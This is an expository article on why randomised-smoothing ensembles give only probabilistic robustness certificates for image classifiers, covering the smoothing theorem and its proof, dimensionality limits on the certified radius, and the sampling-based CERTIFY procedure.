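# Why ensembles built on random input noise give only probabilistic robustness guarantees

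## Background: robustness certificates and two kinds of ensemble

Randomised smoothing is a method for protecting a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, against small malicious changes to its input. It runs one trained model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the class that the model outputs most often. The runs form an ensemble, and a theorem gives a distance around the input within which the ensemble's prediction stays the same. For a neural network, it is impossible to count how often the model outputs each class across all possible noise values, because there are infinitely many. Software estimates these frequencies from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

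### Adversarial perturbations

Deep neural networks that classify photographs accurately can fail after deliberately computed changes too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to change the classifier's answer.

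The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered it imperceptibly and changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture, gives the labels as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after. The attack computes the gradient of the network's training loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves each value once, by a fixed amount $s$, in the direction that raises the loss. The value of $s$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

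Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes to the input are enough. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, shifting every value by $s$ in the worst direction moves the output by $smn$. No single value moves by more than $s$, but the total effect grows with the number of values, and a photograph has many thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that the same adversarial example often fools several networks, even ones with different architectures or training images, and that averaging models does not significantly reduce vulnerability. Combining models into an ensemble is therefore not enough to make them robust. Researchers still study the effect, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which argues for the claim in its title.

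To call a perturbation small, we need a way to measure its size. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An $\ell_2$ distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

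A perturbation can be tiny by one measure and sizeable by the other. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one brightness level gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1/255, the smallest possible, but an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.5. At that $\ell_2$ distance, Cohen and colleagues could correctly classify and certify only 29% of their test photographs. Neither distance captures everything an attacker might do. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) mentions a sticker in a car's field of vision, which changes a few pixels by a lot, and excludes attacks that no such measure can bound.

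### From broken defences to certificates

The early defences were heuristics, and Lecuyer and colleagues describe how attacks defeated some of them. Distillation, which trains a network on the outputs of another network, looked robust until a later attack broke it. Other researchers argued that the slight rotation and scaling from a moving camera would protect real systems, but a later attack worked despite these changes.

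Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, was the most successful empirical defence when Cohen and colleagues surveyed them in 2019. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate of one type of network under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. However, the 17.9% figure applies only to that one attack. Cohen and colleagues point out that when an attack fails against such a network, we can conclude only that this particular attack found no adversarial example.

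A certificate takes the attack out of the argument. It is a statement that the prediction at an input does not change within a stated distance of it, whatever method the attacker uses. That distance is the certified radius. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, set out the definitions in a form that suits ensembles. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at an input $x$, with radius $R$, if

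$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le R.$$

A certifier returns a predicted class and a yes or no indicating whether that prediction is certified within radius $R$. It is sound if it never certifies a prediction that can change within that radius. A single certified input $x$ makes the certifier unsound if some $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$ receives a different class, whether or not the prediction at $x'$ is also certified.

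A certificate can be valid even when the predicted class is wrong. For example, a network that labels a panda image "gibbon" throughout a ball of radius 1 is locally robust there. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the certifier certifies at a given radius. If a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and a certifier certifies 55 of those 80 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 55%. If the certifier is sound, no attacker who stays within that radius can push accuracy on these images below 55%, even with a new attack. For images outside the test set, the figure is an extrapolation, as ordinary test accuracy is.

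A sound certifier need not certify every robust input. An exact certifier determines whether any perturbation within the radius changes the class. A conservative certifier either issues a certificate or gives no answer, and it may give no answer for a robust input. Exact certification is easy for a two-class linear classifier, which returns the sign of $w^\top x + b$, because the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|_2$ and no smaller perturbation can change the class.

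Neural networks are much harder to certify. Exact certification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a standard piecewise linear component, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations, and even those networks needed a form of training that restricted what they could express. Conservative methods can handle larger networks because they compute bounds instead of exact answers. Some bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Others compute an outer estimate of the values each layer can reach, one layer at a time. As of 2019, none of these methods had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

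A loose bound means fewer certificates or smaller radii, but the certificates are still deterministic, meaning that every one issued is true under the stated assumptions.

### Ensembles of models and ensembles of noise

"Ensemble" usually means a set of trained models and a rule that combines their outputs. Mangal and colleagues divide such ensembles by how much of each constituent model the rule can use. A white-box ensemble averages the models' logits, the raw class scores behind each prediction, and a certifier treats the averaged model as one large network. A black-box ensemble uses only each model's predicted class and whether that prediction is certified as robust. A composition rule, such as voting, combines these into one class and one certificate.

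The ensemble has a finite and usually small number of constituent models, so software can run them all. The combined certificate can be trusted if it must be true whenever every constituent certificate is true. Only some rules for combining certificates guarantee this, and whether a rule does is a question of logic that doesn't involve chance.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) discuss "noise-induced ensembles" in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. These are built differently, from a single trained model called the base classifier $f$. Each possible noise value $\varepsilon$ defines a slightly different classifier, which sends $x$ to $f(x + \varepsilon)$, and the ensemble consists of all these classifiers, each weighted by the probability of its noise. The noise is most commonly Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value has an independent draw from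 a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to it. If every member's vote were counted, the result would be the smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ is most likely to output on $x$ plus noise.

When $f$ is a neural network, no usable formula gives the share of the infinitely many possible noisy copies of an input that $f$ assigns to each class. Cohen and colleagues call this the method's one major drawback. Their software estimated the winning class's share by running $f$ on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Such an estimate is close to the true share with high probability, but it is still based on a sample, whereas the vote of an ensemble of five trained models can be counted in full.

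### The origins of smoothing

Cohen and colleagues credit two earlier groups with similar heuristics but no proofs. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee, in a system they named PixelDP. They based it on differential privacy, a theory of how to compute on a database without exposing individual records. A randomised computation is differentially private if altering one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by no more than a fixed factor plus a small constant. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The same inequality then limits how much a small perturbation can change the average score of each class. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no permitted perturbation can put another class in the lead.

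This test is exact, and Lecuyer and colleagues state that it has no failure probability of its own. The failure probability comes from estimating the average scores with repeated noisy runs, and more runs can make it as small as the user likes. On ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues reported 60% certified accuracy against perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.1.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy inequality with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When the leading class was far ahead, which they describe as the most common case, their guaranteed distance was more than twice PixelDP's for the same votes. They also had to estimate the votes, and they used 95% confidence intervals.

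Cohen and colleagues then proved a tight result for Gaussian noise and $\ell_2$ distance, with a radius that grows with the noise level and the leading class's margin. Tight means that no larger radius can be proved from the class probabilities alone. For any perturbation beyond that radius, some base classifier with the same probabilities gives a different smoothed prediction. On ImageNet they reported 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, five times the radius in Lecuyer and colleagues' result. The two teams used different networks, so the theorem may not account for the whole gain. But when Cohen and colleagues applied all three formulas to one smoothed classifier, theirs gave the highest certified accuracy.

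All of this progress came from sharper theorems, which give a larger certified radius for the same estimated vote but do not remove the need to estimate it.

### Two meanings of "certified"

"Certified" has two meanings in computing that are easy to confuse, and Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) distinguish them in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. In work on robustness, certification bounds a model's behaviour near one input. In formal verification, it is a proof that a piece of software does exactly what its specification requires, and a machine can check that proof step by step. Their example of the second meaning is a certified compiler, which either translates a legal program correctly or reports an error. They add that many robustness techniques in current use, despite their theorems, offer only probabilistic guarantees that no adversarial example lies nearby.

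Either kind of certification can exist without the other. A programmer could prove that a sampling certifier implements its algorithm correctly, and the certifier would still occasionally issue a false certificate, because the algorithm allows some errors. A correct theorem about smoothing also doesn't rule out bugs in the code that applies it.

A certificate computed by sampling is a probabilistic certificate, meaning that the procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most $\alpha$, the failure probability, over the certifier's random draws. Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001 in most of their experiments. The question for both kinds of ensemble is which guarantees are certain, which hold only with high probability, and whether the latter can be made certain without giving up sampling.

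## The smoothing theorem: how Gaussian noise yields a robustness radius

For an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier $g$ takes the vote of the base classifier $f$ over all noise values:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big).$$

The probability of class $c$ is the integral of the Gaussian density centred at $x$ over the region of input space where $f$ returns $c$.

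Write $p_A$ for the probability of the most likely class, $c_A$, and $p_B$ for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x+\delta) = c_A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, 90% of draws fall below about 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. The theorem still holds if a lower bound replaces $p_A$ and an upper bound replaces $p_B$, as long as the lower bound is at least as large as the upper bound. It holds for any $f$, including a network of any size or a random function.

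### The proof with two classes

With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, so the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. We need to show that $c_A$ keeps more than half of the vote when an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$.

The attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x+\delta$, but the region where $f$ returns $c_A$ stays where it was. That region contains a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, and the proof finds the smallest share of the shifted cloud that it could contain. The two clouds overlap, so this share cannot be zero.

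How small it can be depends on where the region lies. At a point $z$, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio rises as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$ and stays the same as $z$ moves perpendicular to $\delta$. To build the worst possible region, we add points in order of increasing ratio until the region contains a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Here the boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$.

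The half-space is the worst case by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Any other region with the same share of the first cloud must swap part of the half-space for points beyond its boundary. The second cloud is denser relative to the first at those points, so the swap increases the region's share of the second cloud.

Only the position along $\delta$ matters for a half-space, and along any line the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The boundary must therefore lie at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The centre of the second cloud is closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the worst-case probability of $c_A$ after the attack is

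$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the theorem.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and $f$ returns "panda" on 90% of the noisy copies. Then $R = 0.5 \times 1.28$, or about 0.64. After a perturbation of length 0.4, "panda" still has a probability of at least 0.68. At length 0.64 the guaranteed minimum falls to one half, and at length 0.8 it is only 0.38, so another class could be more probable. The radius increases to 1.16 if $p_A$ is 0.99, and to 1.55 if $p_A$ is 0.999.

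With more than two classes, the worst case for the runner-up is a second half-space on the far side, and its probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Setting this maximum equal to the minimum for $c_A$ gives the general formula. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the general formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the two-class formula, which treats all other classes as one opponent with probability 0.4, gives 0.13. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the general formula, unlike the two-class formula, can certify a prediction even when $p_A$ is below one half.

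### The Lipschitz form

Cohen and colleagues also describe a more general result, which they credit to Levine and co-authors and to Salman and co-authors (both 2019). Let $h$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over Gaussian noise centred at $x$. Then the function $x \mapsto \Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$:

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

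The base classifier can jump from one class to another between neighbouring points. Averaging over noise makes the probability of each class change gradually, and $\sigma$ limits how fast it can change.

To derive the radius, for each class let $h$ be 1 where $f$ returns that class and 0 elsewhere. A perturbation $\delta$ lowers the transformed score of $c_A$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises that of any other class by no more than that. In the panda example, $c_A$'s lead is $1.28 - (-1.28) = 2.56$ and shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, so it stays positive at distances below 0.64.

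Both versions of the argument compare how much of each of two clouds lies in the same region. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that a class's share of the vote can overstate its region's share of the cloud when a system discards some noisy copies, such as those on which the model has low confidence, and counts votes only among the rest. If the system discards 90% of the copies and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, the region where the system keeps a copy and assigns it that class contains only 9% of the cloud.

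In their one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 1$, the winning class has 57.6% of the votes left after filtering. The formula turns this into a radius of 0.19, but the prediction already changes at a distance of 0.10. If the votes are instead counted as shares of all copies, the two classes have probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136, and the formula gives the correct radius of 0.10. Filtering is safe if the set of retained inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a published confidence filter without this property, Khilji and colleagues verified that labels change inside the supposedly certified radius.

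### A certain statement about an integral

The theorem has no failure probability. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are exact, or are valid lower and upper bounds respectively, then $g$ is constant for every perturbation within $R$. The guarantee becomes probabilistic only when software has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample.

For a two-class linear classifier, $p_A$ has a closed form and does not need to be estimated, so the certificate is deterministic. If $f$ returns the sign of $w^\top x + b$, then $p_A = \Phi\big(|w^\top x + b| / (\sigma\|w\|_2)\big)$. Substituting this into the formula for the radius cancels $\sigma$ and leaves $R = |w^\top x + b|/\|w\|_2$, the true distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. The smoothed classifier $g$ agrees with $f$ everywhere.

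The theorem applies to $g$, not to the network $f$ inside it. In the panda example, $f$ returns some other class on one noisy copy in ten, and its output may also change under a perturbation much smaller than 0.64. Certifying $g$ therefore gives no guarantee about the result of running $f$ once on the clean image.

### What tightness means

The radius is tight because, with two classes, the half-space classifier that is the worst case in the proof has the required $p_A$, and its smoothed prediction changes as soon as the perturbation is longer than $R$. For the general formula, Cohen and colleagues assume that $p_A + p_B \le 1$. This assumption does not restrict the result, because if the bounds violate it, lowering the bound on $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$ satisfies it and gives a larger radius.

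A given network can remain robust beyond $R$ even though the bound is tight. A linear classifier fails just outside $R$, but Cohen and colleagues also construct the opposite case. The input is a single number, $\sigma = 1$, and $f$ returns class $-1$ on an interval around zero and class $1$ everywhere else. If the interval runs from $-0.613$ to $0.613$, it contains 46% of the noise centred at zero and less of the noise centred anywhere else. So $g$ returns class $1$ for every input, and no attack can change it. At zero, however, $p_A$ is 0.54, so the certified radius is 0.10.

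More samples would not increase the certified radius, because the calculation already uses the exact value of $p_A$. The certificate must hold for every base classifier with $p_A = 0.54$, and one of them is a half-space classifier whose boundary is 0.10 from the input.

### More noise, less accuracy

The radius is proportional to $\sigma$, so adding more noise can enlarge it, but noise also obscures the photograph and lowers $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives certified accuracy at five radii. At radius 0, this is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

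| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros are partly due to sampling, because 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about $3.8\sigma$. Sampling does not explain the first column, where ordinary accuracy falls by 36 percentage points from the lowest noise level to the highest. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

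The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A Gaussian noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the noise has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the panda example. Almost no noisy copy is close to the original photograph, and a network trained only on clean images may fail on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

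### From Euclidean distance to single pixels

Many attacks are limited in $\ell_\infty$ distance instead. If each of the $d$ input values changes by $t$, the total change has $\ell_2$ length $t\sqrt{d}$, so a certified $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees only an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$.

For the 224 by 224 image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to $0.64/388 = 0.00165$ in every value, which is less than half a brightness level. A standard test in computer vision allows changes of up to eight levels. Covering those changes requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 12.2. With $p_A = 0.9$, that radius requires $\sigma = 9.5$, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

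Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, but several groups showed in 2020 that changing the noise helps little for distances like $\ell_\infty$. Their results cover the whole family of $\ell_p$ distances, $\big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$, where $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean distance and $\ell_\infty$ is the limit as $p$ grows.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution whatsoever. They require it to work for every base classifier: wherever the leading class is ahead by more than $\Delta$ in probability, no perturbation of $\ell_p$ length up to $r$ may change the smoothed prediction. For $p > 2$, at least 99% of the noise components $\eta_i$ must then satisfy

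$$\mathbb{E}\,\eta_i^2 \;\ge\; C\, r^2\, d^{\,1-2/p}\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}$$

for some constant $C$. For $\ell_\infty$ the required variance grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, whereas for $p \le 2$ it can stay constant.

The proof starts by noting that if some base classifier could reliably tell the noise distribution from a shifted copy, an attacker could use that shift to overturn the vote. A change of $r$ in every pixel value is a shift of Euclidean length $r\sqrt{d}$. The noise has to make shifts of this length hard to detect in many perpendicular directions at once, so it must be large in almost every component. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the Gaussian radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best smoothing can do for $\ell_\infty$.

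The result describes how the noise must grow, but it is weak at the image sizes in use. A companion theorem gives a lower bound on the total noise with an explicit constant, $1/800$. For the 224 by 224 image, eight brightness levels and a lead of 0.8, it requires a typical noise of only 0.24 per pixel value. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate at about that level, which is far below the 9.5 that Gaussian smoothing needs. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a better noise distribution at this size.

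A second result closes most of that room for the usual kinds of noise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that each component is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero with variance $\sigma^2$. If $p_A \ge 1/2$ and $p_A + p_B \le 1$, the largest $\ell_p$ radius that holds for all base classifiers with these probabilities is at most

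$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\; d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

Their worst-case classifier uses only the sum of the pixel values. The sum of many independent noise terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term, so other noise has the same limitation as Gaussian noise. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the bound for $\ell_\infty$ is $2.24\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, while Gaussian smoothing achieves $1.28\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, so no noise of this type can improve on Gaussian smoothing by more than a factor of 1.75 at these probabilities. Certifying eight brightness levels would still need a standard deviation of at least 5.4.

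This bound becomes loose as $p_A$ approaches 1. Kumar and colleagues give a sharper bound for noise with density proportional to $e^{-(|z|/b)^q}$ and $q \ge 1$, which includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. It replaces $1/\sqrt{1-p_A}$ with a multiple of $\sqrt{\log(1/(1-p_A))}$, and likewise for $p_B$. It applies when both probabilities are more than $e^{-d/4}$ away from 0 and 1, which excludes almost nothing for an image. Within this family, Gaussian noise is optimal up to a constant factor. Uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$ is much worse, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius below $2b/d$. A radius of eight brightness levels on the 224 by 224 image would require $b$ to be over 2,300.

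Yang and co-authors reached a related conclusion in the same year for $\ell_p$ distances with sufficiently large $p$. According to *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020), they showed that a smoothed classifier can stay accurate only if its certified radius is at most of the order of $d^{1/p - 1/2}$.

Blum and colleagues infer that for large enough images the noise must overwhelm the content. Their theorem does not prove this, and whether it holds depends on what the additional pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues consider a classifier that first averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so an image with twice the resolution in each direction can take twice the noise without any change in the predictions, and the $\ell_2$ radius doubles. Because $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, the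 $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same.

The Euclidean radius doesn't shrink as the dimension $d$ grows, although a bound from 2021 can give that impression. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes it from Wu and co-authors. For any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is less than $5/\sqrt{d}$ times the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise almost equal to $p_A$. For Gaussian noise in high dimensions, that ball has a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the factors of $\sqrt{d}$ cancel and the limit stays at about $5\sigma$ as $d$ grows.

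### Using more information about the classifier

The 2020 results of Blum, Kumar and their colleagues concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same class probabilities. A certifier that uses more information about $f$ or $g$ can rule out some of the worst cases.

Mohapatra and colleagues also use the gradient of $g$ at $x$, the direction and rate at which the class probability changes. In the example with the interval around zero, the gradient is zero by symmetry. This rules out a half-space classifier with the same $p_A$, which has the steepest gradient possible. With this one additional fact, the certified radius in the example rises from 0.10 to about 0.43, though the true radius is infinite.

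Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the class probabilities of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier equal their Taylor series around any point. In principle, then, all the derivatives at $x$ determine $g$ everywhere and give the exact region in which $c_A$ keeps more than half the vote. They conclude that the impossibility results cannot extend to certificates based on these derivatives. This conclusion holds in a limit that no certifier reaches, since software also has to estimate each derivative from noisy runs. Using the gradient alone, they report large gains for $\ell_1$ distance and for attacks on a single colour channel, but only small ones for general $\ell_2$ attacks.

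Another option is to restrict the base classifier. Lee and colleagues obtain larger certificates when $f$ is a decision tree. Delattre and colleagues assume that $f$ returns scores between 0 and 1 with a known Lipschitz constant, which rules out the abrupt jump of a half-space classifier and increases the radius, most of all when $p_A$ is low. This constant is hard to find. For a standard 110-layer network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound of about 10 billion, which is too large to be useful. A search by gradient ascent found a value of 19 near the test inputs, but a search can miss the steepest point, so this value cannot support a certificate. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their improved accuracy figures as approximations, not guarantees. For a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the valid bound was 6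 and the search found 4.8, close enough for the bound to be useful.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead projects the input into a space with far fewer dimensions before adding the noise. The projection removes features that carry little information about the data but that an attacker could exploit. Earlier work had found that methods that vary the noise by input or by direction suffer from the same curse of dimensionality.

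## Certification by sampling: where the probability enters

The smoothing theorem needs the exact value of $p_A$ or a valid lower bound on it, and for a neural network a certifier has to get that bound by sampling.

### Why exact counting is out of reach

Cohen and colleagues state without proof that nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly when $f$ is a neural network. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) gives a more precise reason for this by proving that counting the inputs on which a network has a given property is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. No known algorithm solves a #P-hard problem in polynomial time.

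The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a set of clauses, and it is true if every clause contains at least one true term. Each entry of the network's input is $-1$ or $1$ and stands for a truth value. One unit per clause outputs 1 if any term in the clause is true, and a final unit outputs 1 if all the clause units do. Counting the inputs for which the network outputs 1 therefore counts the ways to make the formula true, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

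This proof concerns binary inputs, but it extends to Gaussian noise if we add a layer in front of the network that keeps only the sign of each value. When the noise is centred at zero, every pattern of $m$ signs is equally likely, so the probability of output 1 is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$. Computing that probability exactly would therefore also give the number of solutions.

Just finding out whether a class occurs at all can be hard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a permitted output is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer.

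Both results describe the worst case, and some networks are easier to verify. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents an algorithm that proves bounds on a network's output probabilities without sampling. Branch and bound splits the input space into pieces, bounds the network's output on each piece, and splits again wherever the bounds are too loose. It can be used, for example, to prove that a network making hiring or credit decisions treats groups equally. Such a network may have few inputs, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and halving the range of each value once gives $2^{150{,}528}$ pieces.

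Sampling avoids this problem because its accuracy does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. The sampled share of votes from $n$ noisy copies has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.0016 for 100,000 copies.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues' certifier, CERTIFY, takes the base classifier $f$, the noise level $\sigma$, an input $x$, two sample sizes $n_0$ and $n$, and the failure probability $\alpha$.

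1. Run $f$ on $n_0$ noisy copies of $x$ and take the most frequent class as a guess, $\hat c_A$.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ new noisy copies and count the votes for $\hat c_A$. Call this number $k$.
3. From $k$, $n$ and $\alpha$, compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the true probability of $\hat c_A$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is not above one half, abstain.
5. Otherwise return the class $\hat c_A$ and the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

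The first sample can be small because a wrong guess is harmless. Cohen and colleagues use $n_0 = 100$. Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 55% and 45%. In about 13% of runs, the second class will lead among the first 100 copies. Its true probability is below one half, so the larger sample will almost certainly give a bound below one half, and CERTIFY will abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the certifier would otherwise test a class on the same copies it used to select that class. If two classes are almost equally likely, either could get an unusually high count by luck, so reusing the copies would roughly double the chance of a false certificate.

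The third step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a method from 1934 for estimating an unknown proportion. The bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \alpha.$$

The left side is the probability of getting $k$ or more votes if the true share is $p$. For any smaller share, this probability is below $\alpha$. The bound can therefore exceed the true share only if the count is among the highest outcomes, which together have probability at most $\alpha$. The solution is a quantile of the Beta distribution, the form that Liang (2025) uses in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, and standard software computes it directly.

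With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, a class needs about 50,490 votes to pass the test in step 4. Step 5 uses the two-class formula. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up, so this simplification tends to make little difference.

If the lower bound is valid and above one half, the theorem applies and the certificate is true. CERTIFY can issue a false certificate only when the bound is invalid, so the probability of a false certificate is at most $\alpha$.

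### A worked example

Take the panda photograph again, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. "Panda" wins among the first 100 copies and then gets 90,000 votes out of 100,000. The estimated share is 0.9, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100{,}000} = 0.00095$. The Clopper-Pearson bound lies about three standard deviations lower, at 0.8970. This is above one half, so CERTIFY returns "panda" with the radius

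$$R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.8970) = 0.5 \times 1.265 = 0.632.$$

If we knew $p_A$ was exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.641. Sampling therefore reduces the radius by about 1.3% and introduces the failure probability.

Certification by sampling also takes time. On one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. They certified only 500 ImageNet images, which took about 15 hours of computing. Certifying all 50,000 images in the validation set would have taken 64 days.

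### What the failure probability means

The failure probability refers to the certifier's random draws. For a fixed input $x$, both $p_A$ and the true radius within which $g$ is constant are definite but unknown numbers. If we ran CERTIFY on $x$ repeatedly with fresh noise and $\alpha = 0.001$, on average at most one run in a thousand would issue a false certificate.

$\alpha$ bounds the probability that sampling produces a false certificate, not the share of attacks that succeed. If a certificate is true, no perturbation shorter than $R$ changes the prediction of $g$, however many the attacker tries. If it is false, at least one perturbation shorter than $R$ does change the prediction, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

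The guarantee also applies only if the input is chosen before the noise values are drawn. Someone who already knows the 100,000 values could search for an input on which they give a misleading count.

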